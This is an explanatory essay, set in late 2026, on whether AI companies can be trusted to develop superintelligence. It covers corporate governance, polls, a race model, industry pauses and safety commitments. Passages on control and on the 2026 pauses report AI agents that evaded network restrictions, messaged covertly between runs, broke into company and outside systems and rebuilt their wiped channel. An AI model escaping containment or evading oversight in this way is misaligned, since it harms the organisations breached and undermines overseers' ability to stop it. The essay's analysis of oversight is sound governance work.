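# Who should be trusted to develop superintelligence? AI companies, their leaders and researchers, and the checks on them

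## Who is building superintelligence, and what would it mean to trust them?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Nobody has built it yet, but a handful of companies are trying. The industry calls them frontier developers, or labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models themselves instead of building products on another company's models. Their executives and researchers decide what to train, what to test for, when a model is safe enough to release and whether to stop. Those decisions could affect many people who have no say in them.

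The companies use the word "superintelligence" more loosely. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described it as AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert level in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

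Three and a half years later, that forecast looks much less strange. The strongest models of December 2026 work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps with little human direction. They already outdo most specialists in parts of mathematics and programming, though they are still far from doing so in nearly every field. AI also does a growing share of the work of building AI models, which includes proposing changes, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. If today's model shortens the work on the next one, the next one arrives sooner and is better at the same work. This process, called automated AI research, is the main reason the companies expect progress to speed up. How much it can speed up progress is uncertain, because experiments also need computing power and time, which faster coding does not supply.

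For people outside the companies, the speed of development matters as much as the systems' capability. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between failing to understand systems that have already been built and building systems faster than anyone can check them. It attributes the lack of checking more to choice than to scientific limits, because checking takes time and a race leaves no time for it.

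### The developers

The table shows the main developers as of early December 2026. If a developer belongs to a larger company, the votes shown are the parent's.

| Developer | Chief executive | Legal form | Who holds the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Public benefit corporation under nonprofit control | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors |
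| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed corporation | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half through supervoting shares |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Listed corporation | Zuckerberg holds a majority through supervoting shares |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit corporation | Musk holds a majority through supervoting shares |
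| Microsoft AI | Satya Nadella (parent company) | Division of Microsoft, a listed corporation | One vote per share, and no shareholder has a majority |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Privately held company | Not public |

Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, make the best models that anyone can download and run, but these models are some months behind the leading American ones.

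A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. The law does not say how much weight each should get. In Delaware, whose law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue over how directors strike this balance, so members of the public cannot do so even if the company has harmed them. This structure therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do it.

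Under nonprofit control, an organisation with no owners chooses the directors of a company that has owners. This is meant to let a board with a duty to a mission replace a company board that has drifted from that mission. Anthropic's trust has a similar purpose but works through a special class of shares.

Supervoting shares give their holders more voting power than their economic stake alone would. Alphabet and Meta each have a class of shares with ten votes apiece. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder holds ten shares with ten votes each while the public holds 90 with one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but casts 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, which is enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

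Most of these developers have also published a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what it will do when a model has them. The developer writes the policy and can rewrite it. It also usually runs the tests and decides whether a model has one of these capabilities.

### What trust would have to cover

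People who argue about whether to trust an AI company are often answering different questions. It helps to separate four of them.

1. Is the developer competent, at controlling the system as well as at building it?
2. Are its aims good?
3. Do its incentives support those aims?
4. Can anyone else check what it is doing, and stop it?

There is more doubt about whether these companies can control powerful models than about whether they can build them. Making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is watching, is called alignment. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Anthropic also searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude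 models had reached the internet from a test environment and got into the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic deserves credit for looking, but it did so only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, which suggests that nobody had recognised these cases when they happened.

People with good aims can still accept very different trade-offs. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Altman as believing that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI. Altman may be sincere, and societies often make that kind of trade-off, as they do with cars. But Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make this one. Someone who shared all of Altman's values could still think this objection is fair.

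AI companies also face financial pressure. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the news site The Information puts Anthropic's agreements for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026 at up to $517 billion. The company is also preparing to list its shares. A company with commitments that large needs to release strong products on a schedule, whatever its founders hope for. Financial incentives can also favour caution, since a catastrophe would be bad for business, but a catastrophe may never happen, and the company has bills to pay every quarter.

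Competence, aims and incentives are facts about the developer, but whether anyone else can stop it depends on the arrangements around it. Trusting a person is different from relying on a constraint. When you trust a person, you leave a decision to their judgement, knowing that you may not find out in time if the judgement was bad. If you instead rely on a constraint, you expect tolerable behaviour because of something that would still hold if the person were mistaken, changed their mind or left the company. Airline passengers do not need an opinion about the character of the people who run Boeing, so long as a regulator checks the aircraft. But the American regulator let Boeing do much of the checking of the 737 MAX itself, so passengers who thought they were relying on a constraint were in fact trusting the manufacturer. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

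Constraining AI companies shifts much of the trust to whoever operates the constraints. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a supervisor may depend on the company for information and expertise, and that outsiders may struggle to tell whether the supervisor is any good. Whoever holds the power may also want the wrong thing. Austin recounts that in September 2026 President Trump threatened the leading developers with the government's criminal and regulatory power if they tried to slow AI development. Someone who worries about reckless companies would hardly call that a safeguard. Still, a dangerous decision that has to get past two parties with different interests goes ahead only if both fail, which is an advantage even when neither deserves much trust alone.

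### What counts as control

A company can have a safety committee, an outside evaluator and a published policy, and still have nobody who could halt a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as requiring a person who can notice a serious problem, contest the decision behind it, stop the system and undo what it has done. That person must also have something to lose by failing to act. They don't count the ability to warn, audit or recommend as control.

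Their fuller version adds that the intervention has to come while it can still change the outcome. This matters because some decisions are irreversible. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies, so no one controls that decision unless they can block it beforehand.

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got round network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI then rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of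 evaluations restarting. OpenAI did eventually end the episode, but its first attempt to undo the damage failed even though it was a single company with full access to its own systems.

Part of that failure was technical. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor and stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Anthropic's published rules for its models, and a draft code from Microsoft, say that a model must never resist shutdown. These rules address technical control but leave open who could order a shutdown and what would lead them to do it. At present, the abilities to build, check and stop these systems are divided: companies build them and make the decisions, outside evaluators can inspect them and give warnings, and governments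 can regulate only within their borders. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an outside supervisor with the power to halt certain actions.

They also set an easily applied standard of evidence, treating a power to stop as a mere claim unless someone has used or tested it. Their example is Credit Suisse. The Swiss financial regulator voiced concerns for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank, but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

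This definition may be too demanding, since even a well-established bank regulator seems to have fallen short of it. Requiring a personal stake can also backfire. A surgeon whose reputation depends on a low death rate can improve it by turning away the sickest patients, and an official who answers for every AI accident might block everything or hide the evidence. The authors recognize this problem and want any review to judge whether a decision was sound when it was made, regardless of the outcome. They argue from governance theory and analogies with older industries, and they accept that the theory doesn't establish that their measures would work. But the definition can still be used to assess a company's safeguards, even if those measures don't work.

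### How far the public trusts the companies

Most Americans do not trust AI companies, though the size of the majority depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, while 25% had some, 38% not too much and 21% none. The figures were almost identical in August 2024, so this distrust predates the alarming incidents of summer 2026.

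People are harsher when asked about those in charge. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not so much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. The pollsters spoke to 1,202 adults in late September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that tech leaders came last among several groups in a November Pew survey, with 33% of adults having confidence in them.

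Individual executives do no better among young people. In August 2026 a survey for CNBC asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 71% did not trust Zuckerberg, 70% did not trust Musk and 69% did not trust Altman. Nadella was the most trusted of the nine executives listed, at 35%. About three in four did not trust Amodei (The News International, *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds*, 2026), who has made caution a large part of Anthropic's public identity. Part of the reason may be that fewer people know who he is.

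Two other polls had more mixed results. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May and asked whether AI companies and developers "are trying to encourage AI's use to" do various things. Of those surveyed, 78% said yes to giving themselves more power and 71% said yes to making scientific and medical advances, so many people evidently believe both. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gave AI companies a net score of −14 (trust minus distrust) for using AI responsibly, but large tech companies (−18) and news organisations (−22) scored even lower.

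Question wording affects these numbers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of attitudes to AI in general and found that many people choose a middle answer when there is one, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey. But in all five, more people held negative views than positive ones. These results don't show that the companies are untrustworthy, because polls mainly measure reputation and most respondents have no way to judge how well a developer controls its models.

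Polls are better evidence of what people want done, and large majorities favour constraints. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% wanted the federal government to have authority to block a risky one. Yet in a February Pew Research Center survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. The equivalent figure for the companies was 59%.

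## Why do companies that fear superintelligence build it anyway?

Several founders of today's leading AI companies thought advanced AI might wipe out humanity but set out to build it anyway. They reasoned that powerful AI would come whether or not they built it, so it was better for a careful developer to lead than a careless one.

DeepMind's version of the argument is the least explicit. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. But Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was "my number 1 risk for this century", and when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. They evidently thought it mattered who controlled the technology, though they said less about rivals building it first.

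In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later, he emailed Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015, saying the field would need a leading institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

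Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they believed the risk from AI would be lower with their company in the world than without it. He had earlier described the arrival of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He says the plan is a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and market pressure makes other companies copy them, and denies that it is to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. For example, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

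OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they distrusted its direction. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Anyone who thinks they are more careful than the current leaders can give that as a reason to start another company, so this reasoning doesn't limit the number of companies in the race.

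### When would a careful company reduce the risk?

A simple inequality shows what the argument needs. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let r_o be the risk of catastrophe if other companies lead, r_c the risk if the careful company leads, p the careful company's chance of leading, and d the risk it adds by speeding up the race. If the careful company stays out, the risk is r_o. If it enters, the risk is p × r_c + (1 − p) × r_o + d. Entry therefore reduces the risk only if

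p(r_o − r_c) > d.

Suppose the company has a 30% chance of leading, and that the risk is 20% if others lead and 10% if the company leads. The left side, the expected reduction in risk, is 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points. If the company's entry adds 2 points of risk by speeding up the race, the total risk falls from 20% to 19%. If it adds 4 points, the total rises to 21%.

There is some evidence that d is not small. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel later reported in The Atlantic that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot reached OpenAI that autumn, and that OpenAI's leaders then gave staff a few weeks to launch their own, which became ChatGPT. So Anthropic may have sped up the race without releasing anything. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,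 complains more generally that Anthropic's racing leads others to race towards superintelligence too.

Mowshowitz also disputes r_c, calling Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, thinks some Western companies would be more responsible than others if they reached AGI first, but he calls the size of the difference uncertain and says it could change (*Principles for the AGI race*, Saunders, 2024). If the difference is 2 points instead of 10, the company in the example can justify adding only 0.6 points of risk.

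The Race to the Top would strengthen the case for Anthropic. If Anthropic's example makes its rivals safer by an amount b, it does some good even when it loses, and the condition becomes p(r_o − r_c) + (1 − p)b > d. With b at 1 point, the allowance in the example rises from 3 points to 3.7. Amodei's argument probably depends more on b than on p, but outsiders would struggle to measure either.

All of this assumes that somebody will build superintelligence regardless. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first and that the benefits are large. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international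 deal, with development resuming only if that attempt fails. On this view, r_o is not fixed, and a company that insists nobody can stop may be making it harder to stop.

Even if the inequality holds, it may not justify going ahead. The people making the estimates own shares in the company, unlike most of the people bearing the risk. Saunders argues that benefits only 1.1 times the harms would not justify imposing a serious risk on others, and suggests that ten times might. By that standard, d would have to be below 0.3 points in the example, and it would be hard to be confident about a number that small.

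A company that should never have entered the race might still be right to stay in it, because quitting doesn't slow down the rivals it has already sped up. RogerDearnaley gave rough numbers for this argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. If things have about an 80% chance of going well in Anthropic's hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

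This reasoning can keep a company in the race indefinitely, so Saunders wants companies to write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. His example is Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has changed its belief, or whether it has avoided looking at the evidence.

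### A model of the race

A company's carefulness is fixed in the inequality, but precautions take time, so a careful company may have to choose between staying careful and staying ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice mathematically.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

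A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A company can have high enmity without any ill will if it sincerely believes its rivals would misuse superintelligence. The founding argument therefore gives a company a reason to take more risks, even though it is an argument about safety.

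In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If this value is above 1, the teams take every precaution.

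With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, s is 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case and others, all with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

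As one would expect, more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely in this model. More surprisingly, so does knowing more about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can see how close the second team is, and it sets its safety level at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between teams. A leader with a small lead over a rival it fears therefore takes few precautions.

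In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions, but taking fewer precautions makes the winner more dangerous.

The risk falls as μ rises, because capability then counts for more and skipping precautions helps a team less. At high μ, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. With full enmity and μ = 10, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams skip precautions and a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

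These percentages are not forecasts. The paper notes that its model leaves out differences in enmity between teams, uncertainty about safety levels, and how a race develops over time. Readers discussing the model in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong thread, pointed out that it has no government regulator, and that a team may need some safety just to make a product that works. The model also has no accidents before the finish, whereas the accidents of 2026 gave everyone a warning. The knowledge that adds danger in the model is about capability, but a company that could verify its rivals' precautions might feel less need to cut its own.

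### The September 2026 calls to slow down

By late summer 2026, people inside the companies were saying publicly that the race was going too fast. In July, 1,386 employees wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that both companies and countries faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. On September 9, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and judged that the industry was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Two days later, Cawley reported in *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted development to slow down.

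Then, on September 12, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

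He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to the first.

When many researchers called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can now see what goes wrong in current models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is a reasonable account of how the time would be used, but it also means that the companies spent three years reaching the dangerous stage before asking for more time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a simpler case for restraint in *On restraining AI development for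 the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that safety work takes time, even when AI does most of it.

Dario Amodei's rivals replied to his essay within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that Altman also committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators.

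None of the four offered to stop. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already in front. Berkowitz suggests another motive, that the companies wanted to avoid a harsher crackdown by Congress. A leader can be frightened and also see an advantage in saying so, so the statements alone don't show how sincere the leaders were.

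Amodei's limit on slowing down looks a lot like the race model. He wrote that democracies can slow only by as much as American companies lead China's, because beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead. In the model, too, the leader slows down for safety only until its lead is gone. The amount of caution therefore depends on how fast the rival is moving, not on how much time the safety work needs. Lifland thinks that work needs many years, far more than the American lead.

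Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company can still slow its own work despite competition, though it can't slow anyone else's. Christiano likewise says that developers can do a lot on their own to improve matters, including slowing down as necessary. When executives say they can't stop, they usually mean that they would lose their position and might achieve little by stopping.

### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

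Two companies did later slow some of their own work. OpenAI paused eight days after Amodei's essay, following an accident in which an agent in a training run got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November. It shows that OpenAI can stop its most valuable work at short notice, but it is weaker evidence that the company would stop because of a forecast, before anything had gone wrong.

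Anthropic's delay is better evidence on that point. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

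The six-week delay may be substantial commercially, but it does little to slow dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports that, by the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would postpone them by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, including much of the work that leads to more capable models. The model's forecasts are very uncertain, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of a hundred or more for the delay to provide the extra year that Amodei had hoped for.

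Anthropic's experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research looks more useful. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The effects of such a delay add up because each model helps to build the next.

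Outsiders also have trouble telling a real delay from a convenient one. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter named Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would blow the whistle on a fake pause. Evaluators with an employee's access could check, which is a good reason to have them. Although Anthropic gave up very little, the delay is still some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race model, in which nobody gives up any ground.

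### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI once promised to do much more than pause: it would help a competitor. In its 2018 charter, the company said it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

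Saunders asks for this kind of exit, and the race model supports it, since a company that joins a rival leaves one fewer team in the race and a shared project reduces enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge for the same reason. But Saunders, who worked at OpenAI, thought the clause was "mostly" unrealistic.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise, and it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by it. The timing condition no longer looks remote. Christiano notes OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, and if the leading American companies are only a few months apart, at least one rival could also be within two years of AGI. Even then, the charter leaves OpenAI to decide whether the rival is ahead and careful enough to deserve help, and it gives nobody outside the company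 a way to enforce the promise.

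## What have the companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

OpenAI wrote its charter on its own initiative, but since 2023 AI companies have made most of their public promises about safety at the request of governments, which had few laws to use and so asked for voluntary commitments. It is hard to check whether the companies have kept these promises, because the wording is often vague and much of the evidence is internal.

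### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, help outsiders report weaknesses, and develop watermarks for AI-generated content. The remaining commitments were to publish their systems' capabilities and limitations, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

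Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scores all 16 companies on each one. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, which suggests that the companies could also have read the same promise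 in different ways.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the companies that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's existing business practices better. If so, companies may have scored well because they promised to do what they were already doing.

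The scores also varied a lot between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI content | 92% | Half the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically; the others averaged 84% |
| Helping outsiders report weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero; OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three |

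All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, so OpenAI did not earn that point, although it had the highest total score.

### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

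At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish policies explaining how they would measure the risks of their most capable models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, according to a statement by the UK's technology secretary in ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. This second promise goes much further than the White House commitments because keeping it could mean giving up a valuable model, but each company decides for itself how much risk is too much.

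Four more companies later joined the Seoul pledge. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR. Several signatories, including the French developer Mistral, had not, even though publication is the easiest part of the pledge to check.

Most of these policies, called frontier safety frameworks, use if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a stated level of capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, in some cases, before training it further. Such a rule constrains the company only if the threshold is clear and the company has decided in advance what it will do when a model reaches it.

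Most frameworks do badly by that standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ran from 0% (absent) to 100%, with firm commitments scoring higher than statements about what a company "may" do. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

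Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, and nobody should expect a young industry to match nuclear power. But a company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have made their frameworks much better just by borrowing from each other.

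The companies were weakest in areas that matter a lot for superintelligence. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody has thought of yet, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, usually because they didn't define words like "severe". On measures against losing control of a model, nine scored 10% or less, and companies tended to describe research they hoped to do. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

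Governance was weak too, although the companies could have adopted well-established practices from banks and airlines. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance overall, partly because its framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them.

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. They ranked that framework third, with a score of 24%. They disclose the connection, and advice from risk specialists might well produce a better framework, but the ranking would be more convincing if it came from people who had not helped any of the companies being ranked.

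### The AI Safety Index, and the limits of scoring documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than the frameworks. Its July edition assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, from safety benchmarks to the treatment of whistleblowers, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In existential safety, which concerns how companies plan to keep control of very powerful AI, no company got more than a D+.

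The table compares the three assessments for American developers and their main chip supplier, Nvidia.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

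The companies rank in a similar order in all three assessments, which is some reason to believe the ranking. But the assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so they are weaker evidence of how well any company keeps its promises.

A company can keep a promise privately and get no credit for it. Only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have a decent reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, since that would help thieves. The eleven companies that scored zero on weight security may all have neglected it, or some may have protected their weights without publishing how. But at least one company published enough to earn the point on each weight-security indicator, so the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the zeros.

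Scores based on documents can also reward companies for paperwork. Meta got the White House point for protecting children because it works with organisations that fight child abuse, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abusive material there. The framework study gives credit for describing a process, whether or not the process is good, so a company could earn points with a capability threshold set too high to catch anything. Companies may also fail to do what they promised in writing. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report those results.

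The index partly addresses this by surveying the companies. Five of the nine answered, though their answers are still their own accounts. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for restrictions on AI, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company trying to build superintelligence will do badly on that indicator. It is only one of 37, but it measures agreement with the institute more than whether a company keeps its promises.

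### The accord of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises at the White House on September 29, 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Duball calls the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

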